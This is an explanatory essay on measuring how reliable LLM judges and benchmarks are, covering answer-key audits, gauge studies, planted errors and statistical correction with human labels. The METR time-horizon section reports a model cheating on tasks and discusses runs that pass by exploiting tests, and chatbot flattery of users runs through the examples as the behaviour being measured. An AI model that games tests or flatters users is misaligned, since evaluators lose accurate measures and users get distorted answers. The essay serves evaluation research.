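In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models rate figures from computer science papers from 1 to 10. On a test set of 1,200 figures, the best model set-up came within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. Two raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. As Deng and colleagues point out, the two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model is much better than people at judging figures.

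Individual raters' scores contain error, and averaging three or more of them removes much of it. If raters' errors are normally distributed, two raters who agree within one point 71.5% of the time each have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. A new grader with the same amount of error would come within one point of a three-rater average about 81% of the time. Comparing the grader with an average instead of a single rater therefore accounts for nearly ten percentage points of the gap, without any improvement in the grading.

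Most of the figures also had similar scores, since they had all passed peer review. A program that gave every figure the average score, 8.13, would come within one point of the raters' average 87.9% of the time. Its typical error would be 0.57 points. The human raters' typical error was 0.70 when Deng and colleagues compared each rater with the average of the others, so a constant guess looks better than a person by this measure too. A rank correlation is more informative here because a constant guess doesn't rank the figures. The best model's rank correlation was 0.60, which is moderate agreement about which figures are better.

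Raters disagreed most about whether a caption matched its figure. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other only 52.5% of the time. Many of the difficult captions left something out, and raters differed over how much a caption should mention. More careful reading would not settle that, because the raters may have noticed the same omission but applied different standards.

### Items with more than one defensible verdict

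The attenuation formula treats every difference between raters as error. Some differences are errors, as when a tired rater overlooks a word. But two careful raters can reasonably disagree about whether a comment like "typical lawyer" is toxic.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why raters give different answers:

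1. They interpret the item or the instructions differently, and would continue to do so however carefully they worked.
2. They make mistakes through lapses of attention.
3. They think that several answers are reasonable, but the form makes them pick one.

The usual format, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice, mixes all three together. They propose asking each rater instead for a "response set", meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Someone who is torn over a comment can then select both "toxic" and "not toxic". A "maybe" option records the same information if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

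Requiring readers to choose a single answer can change which LLM judge looks best. In this invented example, 60 of 100 comments have one right answer and the other 40 are borderline. Every careful reader accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" for the borderline comments, but chooses "not toxic" if forced to pick one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear comments | 50 | 60 |
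| Verdict on the 40 borderline comments | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with forced choices | 90% | 60% |
| Verdicts that careful readers would accept | 90% | 100% |

Judge A ranks above Judge B under forced choice, even though A makes ten clear mistakes and B makes none. A ranks higher only because, like people, it tends to answer "not toxic" when in doubt.

Guerdan and colleagues found this effect with real models. In the published version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

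Borderline cases remain even with response sets. A company that uses Judge B to estimate how much of its chatbot's output is toxic will get a figure 40 points higher on the borderline comments alone. Whether those comments should count as toxic is a policy decision. Guerdan and colleagues leave it to the evaluator, who chooses what share of raters must find an answer reasonable before it applies. Response sets can also contain mistakes, because a hurried rater may miss a reasonable answer or tick everything. One way to distinguish mistakes from real differences of interpretation is to ask the same raters again with more time, since the mistakes should mostly disappear and the differences should remain.

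### Judges look better where people agree

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Language models proposed the next turn at each point in a dialogue. Five annotators compared each proposal with the writer's own turn for content and style, and decided whether the proposal was a reasonable continuation.

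In a forced-choice pilot study, annotators had to say which of two continuations was more reasonable, but they could not rank them consistently when both made sense. Subasic and colleagues therefore switched to a yes-or-no question. Agreement in the finished collection was still modest, with an average kappa of 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

LLM judges matched the annotators' most common label much more often when the annotators agreed with each other:

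| Annotators who gave the most common label | Judge answering yes or no | Judge using a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The two judges' columns are not comparable with each other, because guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is, but another explanation also fits their results. Where annotators split, their most common label is more likely to be wrong, so even a judge that was equally accurate on every item would match it less often. A yes-or-no judge that was right 93% of the time on every item would produce these results if the annotators' label was right about 80% of the time in the first group, 85% in the second and always in the third. Both explanations may well be partly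 true, and the table cannot show how much of the drop comes from the judge.

Testing a judge only on unanimous items avoids most of the noise in the reference judgments. But those items are the easiest quarter of the collection, so the resulting 93% is weak evidence of how the judge will do on the rest.

### Three audits of answer keys and tests

When raters disagree, an evaluator at least knows that the reference may be unreliable. Benchmarks with a single answer key or an automatic test lack this sign of error, and recent audits found serious faults in three of the best-known benchmarks of this kind.

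In SWE-bench Verified, a system has to fix a reported bug in real software, and its fix is judged by tests written for the original human fix. Three software engineers had already reviewed each candidate problem in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description left out.

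OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. Unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such problems. The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of those 138 but only 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, and The Decoder mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher than 16.4%, because nobody audited the problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept incorrect fixes.

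OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither count would include broken tasks that the filter missed.

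OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an outside check is valuable. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they also include tasks whose tests were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to 24.7% and 23.3% respectively, close to the top of the independent range.

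The audit of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, differed in covering every problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after a human review, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

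| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | Faulty problems | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 200 to 249 | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All problems | 147 | 42% |

The last column still does not rank the three fairly, because the audits used different search methods and counted different kinds of fault.

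### How wrong keys compress scores near the top

Suppose a test has 100 questions and ten of the answers in its key are wrong. Four systems take it:

| System | Questions truly answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 90 |
| Strong, with mistakes only where the key is right | 96 | 86 |
| Middling, with mistakes spread evenly | 50 | 45 |
| Strong, with four mistakes that match the key's | 96 | 94 |

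The perfect system makes no mistakes and the first strong system makes four, but they appear to make 10 and 14, so a large difference in reliability looks modest. The middling system loses only five points, so errors in the key matter less when most failures are real. As systems improve, a growing share of their apparent failures comes from the key, and progress on the benchmark may seem to have stalled. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass honestly, the highest possible honest score was 83.6%.

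The fourth system is more worrying, because it scores higher than the perfect one by repeating the key's errors. Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's later release. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate reached 80.3%, although about 30% of the tasks were broken. Lenient tests, memorised solutions or lucky guesses about what the tests required could each explain part of that result.

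Errors in an answer key can leave the ranking of systems unchanged. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if the errors had caused about the same proportion of each system's correct answers to be marked wrong.

### Recognising a grader that is better than its reference

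If a grader is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key, it loses marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. Its score against the key cannot by itself show that it is better, but Spearman's formula can suggest that it is. The formula estimates the grader's correlation with the true scores by dividing its observed correlation with the reference by the square root of the reference's reliability. That square root is also the reference's own correlation with the true scores, so the grader is estimated to be closer to the truth than the reference if its observed correlation is higher than the reference's reliability.

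By this rule, MTAA may already be better than the two-rater averages in ELLIPSE. MTAA's scores correlated with those averages at 0.72, and the averages had a reliability of 0.67. The estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.82 for the averages, which is the square root of their reliability, and 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88 for MTAA.

The estimate depends on the raters' errors being independent, and Uto warns that shared biases would break this assumption. For example, both raters might favour long essays. If true quality has a variance of 1, this shared preference 0.5 and each rater's private error 1, the raters' average appears to have a reliability of 0.75. A grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only 0.71 and fail the test, while a grader that also reproduced the preference for length would reach 0.87 and pass. MTAA was trained on human scores, so it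 could have picked up such preferences.

A better check is to have new experts decide the cases on which the grader and the reference differ. When verdicts are yes or no, the two are either both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so only the cases where they differ affect which is more accurate. If they differ on 50 of 1,000 cases and the experts side with the grader on 35, the grader is right on 20 more cases than the reference, an advantage of two percentage points. The experts should not know which verdict came from the grader, or read its explanations before deciding. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. This method cannot find errors that the grader and the reference share.

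Some evidence does not depend on human verdicts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the benchmark needs no answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Similarly, if a grader rejects a program the engineers had approved and the program later fails, the grader was right.

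Evaluators can't confirm that a reply is flattering by running a proof checker or waiting for a later failure. They can, however, add flattery to some ordinary replies, so that the correct labels come from the edits rather than from anyone's opinion. A grader that finds more of these additions than people do, without raising more false alarms, is better than people at detecting that kind of flattery. It may be no better at detecting the flattery that chatbots produce on their own, which could be subtler than what the evaluators added.

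## How to find the part that limits an evaluation

An evaluator with the budget for one improvement could add prompts, use a better judge, clarify the rubric or collect more careful reference judgments. The limiting part is the one whose improvement would make the result most precise. Evaluators find it by changing one part at a time and checking whether the result changes.

### The industrial gauge study

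Engineers face a similar problem when a batch of bolts appears to vary in width, because the variation may come from the bolts or from the people measuring them. To find out, they run a gauge study, in which several operators measure the same parts several times without seeing their earlier readings. In the car industry, three operators usually measure each of ten parts two or three times.

Evaluators can run the same study with transcripts in place of parts and graders in place of operators. In this invented example, three graders each score the same three transcripts twice for flattery, on a scale from 0 to 10.

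| Transcript | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Q | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |
| R | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 7, 9 |

Grader C's scores for the same transcript differ by two points, but their averages match grader A's, so averaging more runs would help. Running grader B again would change nothing. B scores transcripts P and Q one point higher than A does, but R four points lower. Subtracting a point from all of B's scores would make the two graders agree on P and Q but widen their disagreement on R. The evaluator should read R, which may contain a kind of flattery that only one of them counts.

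Engineers judge a gauge by dividing the standard deviation of its measurement error by the standard deviation of all the readings. They usually accept the gauge if this ratio is below 10% and reject it if the ratio is above 30%. At 30%, error makes up 9% of the variance, so the reliability coefficient is 0.91. Anand's target of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 45%, which a factory would reject. Factories need the stricter standard because they decide about each part separately, while most evaluations average many transcripts. An evaluator who acts on single verdicts, for example to block individual replies, should aim closer to the factory standard.

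A gauge study cannot detect an error that all the operators share. Factories check for this by measuring a master part whose size they know from a better instrument. Evaluators have no master transcript, but they can use blanks (transcripts known to be free of the behaviour) and replies they have added errors to.

### A sequence of tests

| Test | Result | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade identical material again | Scores change widely | Noise in the grader |
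| Insert blanks | The grader flags many of them | False alarms |
| Insert errors of known size | Scores barely rise | A blind spot in the grader or the rubric |
| Swap the grader and keep the rubric | The gap between systems changes | The graders' preferences |
| Swap the rubric and keep the grader | The gap between systems changes | The definition of the behaviour |
| Add items | The interval narrows and the gap holds | Too few items |
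| Compare with a stronger reference | The gap changes, although all the graders agreed on it | An error that the graders share |

The first five tests reuse stored transcripts or edit them, so they need few resources. Repetition comes first because an evaluator who doesn't know how noisy the grader is may mistake noise for the effect of a later change. Adding items comes late because it makes a biased result look more certain, and because evaluators can estimate its benefit from a pilot.

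Changing several parts at once hides which one affected the result, as happened when Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers for MT-Bench together. Swapping graders can change the gap without showing which grader is right, but testing both on errors of known size can often settle that.

### Adding errors of known size

A chemist who tests water for lead can add a known amount of lead to a sample and see how much the reading rises. If the chemist adds 10 micrograms and the reading rises by 7, the method recovers 70% of the added lead.

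To find where a grader loses resolution, an evaluator can score a reply, add faults of several sizes and score each edited copy. Suppose one undeserved compliment raises the average score by 0.1, two raise it by 1.5 and four raise it by 1.7. The grader barely detects a single compliment and hardly distinguishes two from four. The evaluator should also have people score the edited replies, because four compliments may not be twice as flattering as two.

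A simpler version mixes valid outputs with faulty ones and counts how many of each the grader passes. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, reports such a test of 14 language models. The models passed valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time.

A judge with those error rates hides most of the difference between two systems. If one system's feedback is valid 80% of the time and another's 90%, the judge passes about 91.8% and 93.9%:

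0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.918

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.939

A real gap of ten points therefore appears as a gap of about two. Collecting more feedback would make that estimate more precise but would not make the measured gap larger.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′, which measures how well a grader tells valid feedback from invalid, is about 1.07. A typical judge, which passes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, has a d′ of about 1.08. Gemini was therefore stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

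All 14 judges were reluctant to reject feedback, so combining them by majority vote only reduced the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%. When NUS AICET instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges objected to, the worst-case error fell to 2.8%. That threshold suits these lenient judges, but with stricter ones it would reject too much valid feedback.

### One evaluation from start to decision

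Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot flatters users less than the current one. It will switch only if the improvement is at least 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Both versions answer 200 prompts, and an LLM judge scores every reply. The new version scores 0.6 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.28, so it seems to be an improvement.

The team first runs the judge again on the same replies. A single score has a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs. The gap between versions has a standard deviation of 2.0 from prompt to prompt, so removing all the judge's noise would reduce the margin only from 0.28 to 0.25:

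1.96 × √[(2.0² − 2 × 0.6²) / 200] = 0.25

More runs are not worth doing. The team then inserts 60 clean replies from each version. The judge gives both sets almost the same low scores, so false alarms don't explain the gap.

Next the team makes two edited copies of each of 50 replies. In one copy the chatbot praises the user without reason. In the other it drops a justified objection and agrees with the user. A panel of careful readers finds that each edit makes the reply about two points more flattering. The judge adds 2.1 points for the praise but only 0.3 for the dropped objection.

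A judge model from another developer, using the same rubric, adds 2.0 points for praise and 0.4 for a dropped objection, and it also puts the new version about half a point ahead. Switching to that judge would therefore not fix the problem. The team rereads the rubric and finds that it covers compliments but not giving way to the user. After the team includes a sentence about giving way, the original judge adds 2.0 points for praise and 1.8 for a dropped objection. The team should confirm this on new edits, because it wrote the sentence after seeing the first set.

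Under the new rubric, the new version's lead falls from 0.6 points to 0.1, because that version had mostly replaced compliments with agreement. The margin of error is still 0.28, so the improvement could be as large as 0.38 points, which is below the 0.4 the company needs. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,540 prompts and would not change the decision.

As a last check, three trained readers score both versions' replies to 50 of the prompts. The judge's gap between the versions was 0.5 points larger than the readers' gap under the old rubric and is 0.05 points larger under the new one, with a margin of 0.33 in both cases. The company keeps the new rubric and does not switch chatbots. If it had started by buying more prompts, it would have become more confident in an improvement that came mostly from the old rubric.

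### When another human would not help

A study of image generators shows how the limit can depend on the comparison an evaluator wants to make. Some generators write planning text, called a think block, before they draw. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) replaced this text with alternatives. An LLM judge then scored each image from 0 to 2 on how well it showed its intended subject.

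Four people also labelled 168 of the images. Kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, averaged 0.53 across pairs of people, and the judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58. Replacing the judge with a fifth person would therefore not have made the scores more reliable. The sample contained equal numbers of images for each of the judge's three scores, which probably raised the judge's agreement with people, but the judge was clearly not much worse than a typical person.

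Agreement on single images does not show whether a judge favours one kind of planning text. Xu and colleagues tested for such a bias on the same 168 images and found none, but with only 21 images per kind of text, they could not have detected a bias below about 0.45 points. They then had two people label images for 40 new prompts under four conditions. The judge preferred images made with the benchmark's own short description to those made with the generator's plan by 0.38 points, while the people preferred them by only 0.03.

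Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge has a bias of about 0.35 points on this comparison. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because the two gaps differ by 2.2 standard errors and this was the largest of four comparisons. On the full set of prompts, the judge's preference was only 0.24 points, which is about 1.7 standard errors from the human result if the errors are independent.

They also rescored every image with a second judge, which they describe as coming from a different family, although both judges are Qwen vision models from successive generations. The second judge preferred the benchmark's description by 0.23 points, almost exactly as much as the first did. Related judges may share a preference, so their agreement is weak evidence that the preference is correct. The second judge did help on two other image generators, where it showed almost none of the first judge's preference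 for a sentence from an outside model.

The number of prompts with human labels limited the precision of the disputed comparison. Reducing the standard error of the human result from 0.11 to 0.05 would take about 190 labelled prompts instead of 40. Labelling the extra prompts would be a better use of people's time than getting a third opinion on the same 40.

### When the rubric may leave out what experts value

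Rubric scores can also miss differences that experts describe in their own words. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, had 20 teachers assess lesson activities from three AI systems. The first system answered a simple prompt, the second passed the work along a chain of specialised agents, and the third used three agents that discussed and revised each other's drafts.

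The discussion system averaged 10.05 out of 11 on the rubric, the simple prompt 9.55 and the chain 9.05. These differences were not statistically significant in the main test. In written comments, teachers praised the discussion system's creativity, real-world settings and ready-made worksheets, and complained that handouts from the simple prompt would need a lot of editing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rubric does not measure much of what teachers value.

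The scores were crowded near the top. An LLM judge using the same rubric gave all 120 lessons in a larger set full marks on two of the four criteria, which account for six of the 11 points. One of those criteria was active learning, the only one on which the teachers' scores differed significantly between systems.

But the teachers agreed on rubric scores slightly less often than chance would predict, with an overall kappa of −0.016. Kappa is lower when scores cluster together, so this figure may exaggerate the disagreement. It also doesn't show whether the rubric had the wrong questions or the teachers had different standards. Their comments don't settle this either, because the study reports themes and quotations but not how many teachers made each point.

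To separate these explanations, a new group of teachers could rate the same lessons for creativity and classroom readiness without knowing which system wrote them. If they agreed with each other and the discussion system scored higher, the old rubric was the limit. If they still disagreed, a new rubric alone would not help, and the evaluator would need more teachers or a narrower claim about which teachers the lessons suit.

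### When the tasks and the scoring rule set the limit

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

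In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations.

An invented example shows how a counting rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It completes eight honestly, fails six and passes six by exploiting the test. Suppose also that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The time horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success on these tasks:

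| Treatment of the six cheated runs | Successes to failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 to 12 | 10.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 to 6 | 21.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 14 to 6 | 37.3 hours |

If success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, the three results spread further apart. Rerunning the same tasks would make each result more precise but would not bring them closer together.

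The tasks impose a separate limit. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so only the 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is within the range the tasks can measure. The other two figures depend mostly on extending the curve beyond that range. Longer tasks would extend the range, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count cheating. An evaluator who wants to know what a system can do honestly might count cheated runs as failures, although a system that cheated on a task may also have been able to complete it honestly. Reporting the share of cheated runs alongside each result lets readers apply their own rule.

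### Item response theory for judges

Researchers have also built tools for finding the limiting component from the scores themselves. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each student's ability together with the difficulty of each question. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied it to seven judge models, with responses in place of students and versions of the judging prompt in place of questions. These versions included the original prompt and others with typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms.

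For each version of the prompt, the model estimates how likely the judge is to give a response at least a certain score:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

Here q is the response's estimated quality, b is the quality at which the judge gives a given score or higher half the time, and a is how sharply the judge separates responses near that point. If q is 1, a is 2 and b is 0.5, the judge gives that score or higher 73% of the time. If typing errors in the prompt raise b to 1, the figure falls to 50%.

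Choi and colleagues calculate two measures from the fitted model. "Marginal reliability" is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.7. "Prompt consistency" measures how much the variation in quality among responses with the same score differs between versions of the prompt. It should be 0.1 or lower, where 0 means no difference.

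No judge met the thresholds for both marginal reliability and prompt consistency on every criterion. The two measures can call for different fixes. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, moving from a three-point scale to a five-point one raised its marginal reliability from 0.57 to 0.95, while more detailed instructions improved its prompt consistency from 0.28 to 0.10 (lower is better).

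The method estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can look reliable. The image judges had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with people's. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges with people in a second phase. One measure in that phase compares the overall distributions of estimated quality without matching individual responses, so a judge that swapped the scores of the best and worst responses could score well.

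Prompt consistency can also miss a change in harshness. If a new wording makes the judge score every response one point lower, responses that shared a score still do, so the measure does not change. The shift would not affect a comparison between two chatbots graded with the same prompt, but it would affect the share of responses above a cut-off. The method works only for ratings, not pairwise choices, and the prompt changes were small.

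### Whether a judge follows its own rubric

Many judges score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria. On Arena-Hard's 500 requests, four judge models compared replies with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict each overall verdict from the five scores. Variance the formula cannot predict suggests that the judge used something other than the rubric.

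| Judge | Unexplained variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

Unexplained variance can be high even when a judge follows its instructions, which were to consider how much each criterion should matter for the request. A judge might give most weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry, and a single formula for all requests could not then predict its verdicts well. Fitting the formula separately for each kind of request would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from differences in how the judge weights the criteria.

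Low unexplained variance can be misleading too. A judge that gives all five criteria the same score, based on a general impression, would have no unexplained variance. Feuer and colleagues found some evidence of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Planted errors can help detect this problem as well. If an added factual mistake lowers the style score as much as the correctness score, the judge is not separating the two.

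The benchmark converts verdicts into a ranking with a method like the Elo ratings used in chess. After this conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. But a ranking averages over many requests, which legitimately cancels random departures from the rubric. A judge's consistent departures would remain in the ranking, and the 99.8% figure can't be used to detect them.

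The US research organisation RAND has automated some of these checks. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software that generates and runs tests for any combination of judge model and rubric. They cite research in which a simple judge with a rubric matched or outperformed more complex methods, and conclude that evaluators need reliable graders more than elaborate ones.

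The software tests only the grader, so an evaluation can pass and still have too few items, unrepresentative prompts or a faulty answer key. The software's results also depend on which tests the evaluator sets up. In the invented chatbot evaluation, tests that only added compliments would have detected no problem with the judge.

### What Google and NIST ask evaluators to check

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

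1. Score the same output several times and calculate the variance.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two models on the same output to see where they diverge.

Google treats large swings between runs as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. The rubric is worth checking first, but Zhu and Zhang's experiments show that near-ties and a busy server can also cause swings. Google recommends the chance correction to expose lenient judges, but the hit rate and false-positive rate would show leniency more directly. Lagonsin also reports Google's view that agreement between models can help teams spot deterioration without immediate human review, but models that share an error will keep agreeing.

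NIST, the US government's standards institute, has concentrated on benchmarks as a whole. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

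In a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST recommends a kind of regression that treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger set. The regression estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. All three benchmarks have fixed answers, so the demonstration did not have to account for an LLM judge's preferences.

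The two sets of advice therefore cover different parts of an evaluation. An evaluator following Google's advice would report how steady the judge is and how well it agrees with experts and other models. Under AI 800-3, the evaluator would report how uncertain a system's score is and how much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, combines the two in one regression that estimates both the systems' performance and the quality of the automatic graders. The regression still needs several graders, and some trusted human scores to show which grader is wrong.

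International guidance leaves this diagnosis to evaluators. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published practices that exclude the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. In the invented chatbot evaluation, the judge was consistent, a second model agreed with it and the margin of error was correct, but the rubric had a gap. Comparing the judge's scores with those of experts would have revealed the gap only if the test set they scored contained enough replies in which the chatbot dropped a justified objection.

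## How far human labels can correct an automated grader

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, while careful human labels are usually too expensive for more than a few hundred. An evaluator can have the judge score everything and use the human labels to estimate how far the judge's average score is off. This works even if nobody knows why the judge errs.

### Correcting the judge's average

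Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. When the predictions are a judge's scores, the estimate is:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled set

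In an invented example, an automated grader flags 34% of 10,000 chatbot replies as flattering. People label another 200 randomly chosen replies, and the grader scores those too.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People find flattery** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **People find none** | 21 | 129 | 150 |
| **Total** | 66 | 134 | 200 |

People find flattery in 25% of the labelled replies, while the judge flags it in 33%. The judge's rate is eight percentage points too high, so subtracting eight points from its 34% average gives a corrected average of 26%.

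With N replies in the large set and n in the labelled set, the variance of this estimate is:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the human–judge differences) / n

Here the variance is 0.224/10,000 + 0.124/200 = 0.00064, which gives a margin of error of 5.0 percentage points. The 200 labels alone would give 6.0. Nearly all the variance comes from the labelled set, so scoring another 10,000 replies with the automated grader would barely reduce the margin.

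With a poor judge, this correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether, because the human–judge differences vary more than the human labels do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge a weight, w:

weighted estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the labels alone. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, with a small adjustment for the size of the large set. In the example, the best weight is 0.63. The judge flags 34% of the large set but 33% of the labelled set, which suggests the labelled replies happened to be slightly less flattering than usual. The estimate therefore rises from 25% to 25.6%, with a margin of 4.3 points.

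### Why the labelled replies must be a random sample

Suppose the evaluator had asked people to check only the replies that the judge flagged, because those look the most interesting. People would clear 21 of the 66, so the average difference would be −32 points and the corrected average would be 34% − 32% = 2%. This correction is too large because all the judge's false alarms are among the flagged replies, which makes the average error on flagged replies much larger than the average error on all replies.

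The evaluator can favour some replies when selecting which ones to send for human labelling, as long as each reply's chance of selection is fixed in advance. A selected reply that had a one in ten chance then counts as ten replies in the calculation. Kim (2026) uses this method in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* to design more efficient studies, assigning more human ratings to the kinds of evaluation where human and LLM ratings are harder to predict from each other.

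### How many labels a judge is worth

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the gain depends only on ρ, the correlation between human and judge scores:

effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Multiplier | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2,051 |

The judge's scores in the example have a correlation of 0.70 with the human labels. With 10,000 of these scores, the 200 labels already give an estimate as precise as 385 labels would give alone, close to the limit of 392. Doubling the effective number of labels narrows the margin of error by only 29%, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

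*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and the human labels, which is a correlation of about 0.63. It says the human labels are then as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels used without the judge. It also warns against trusting perfect agreement on a small sample. By the rule of three, a judge that agrees with people on all 30 replies in a sample could still disagree with them on up to 10% of replies overall.

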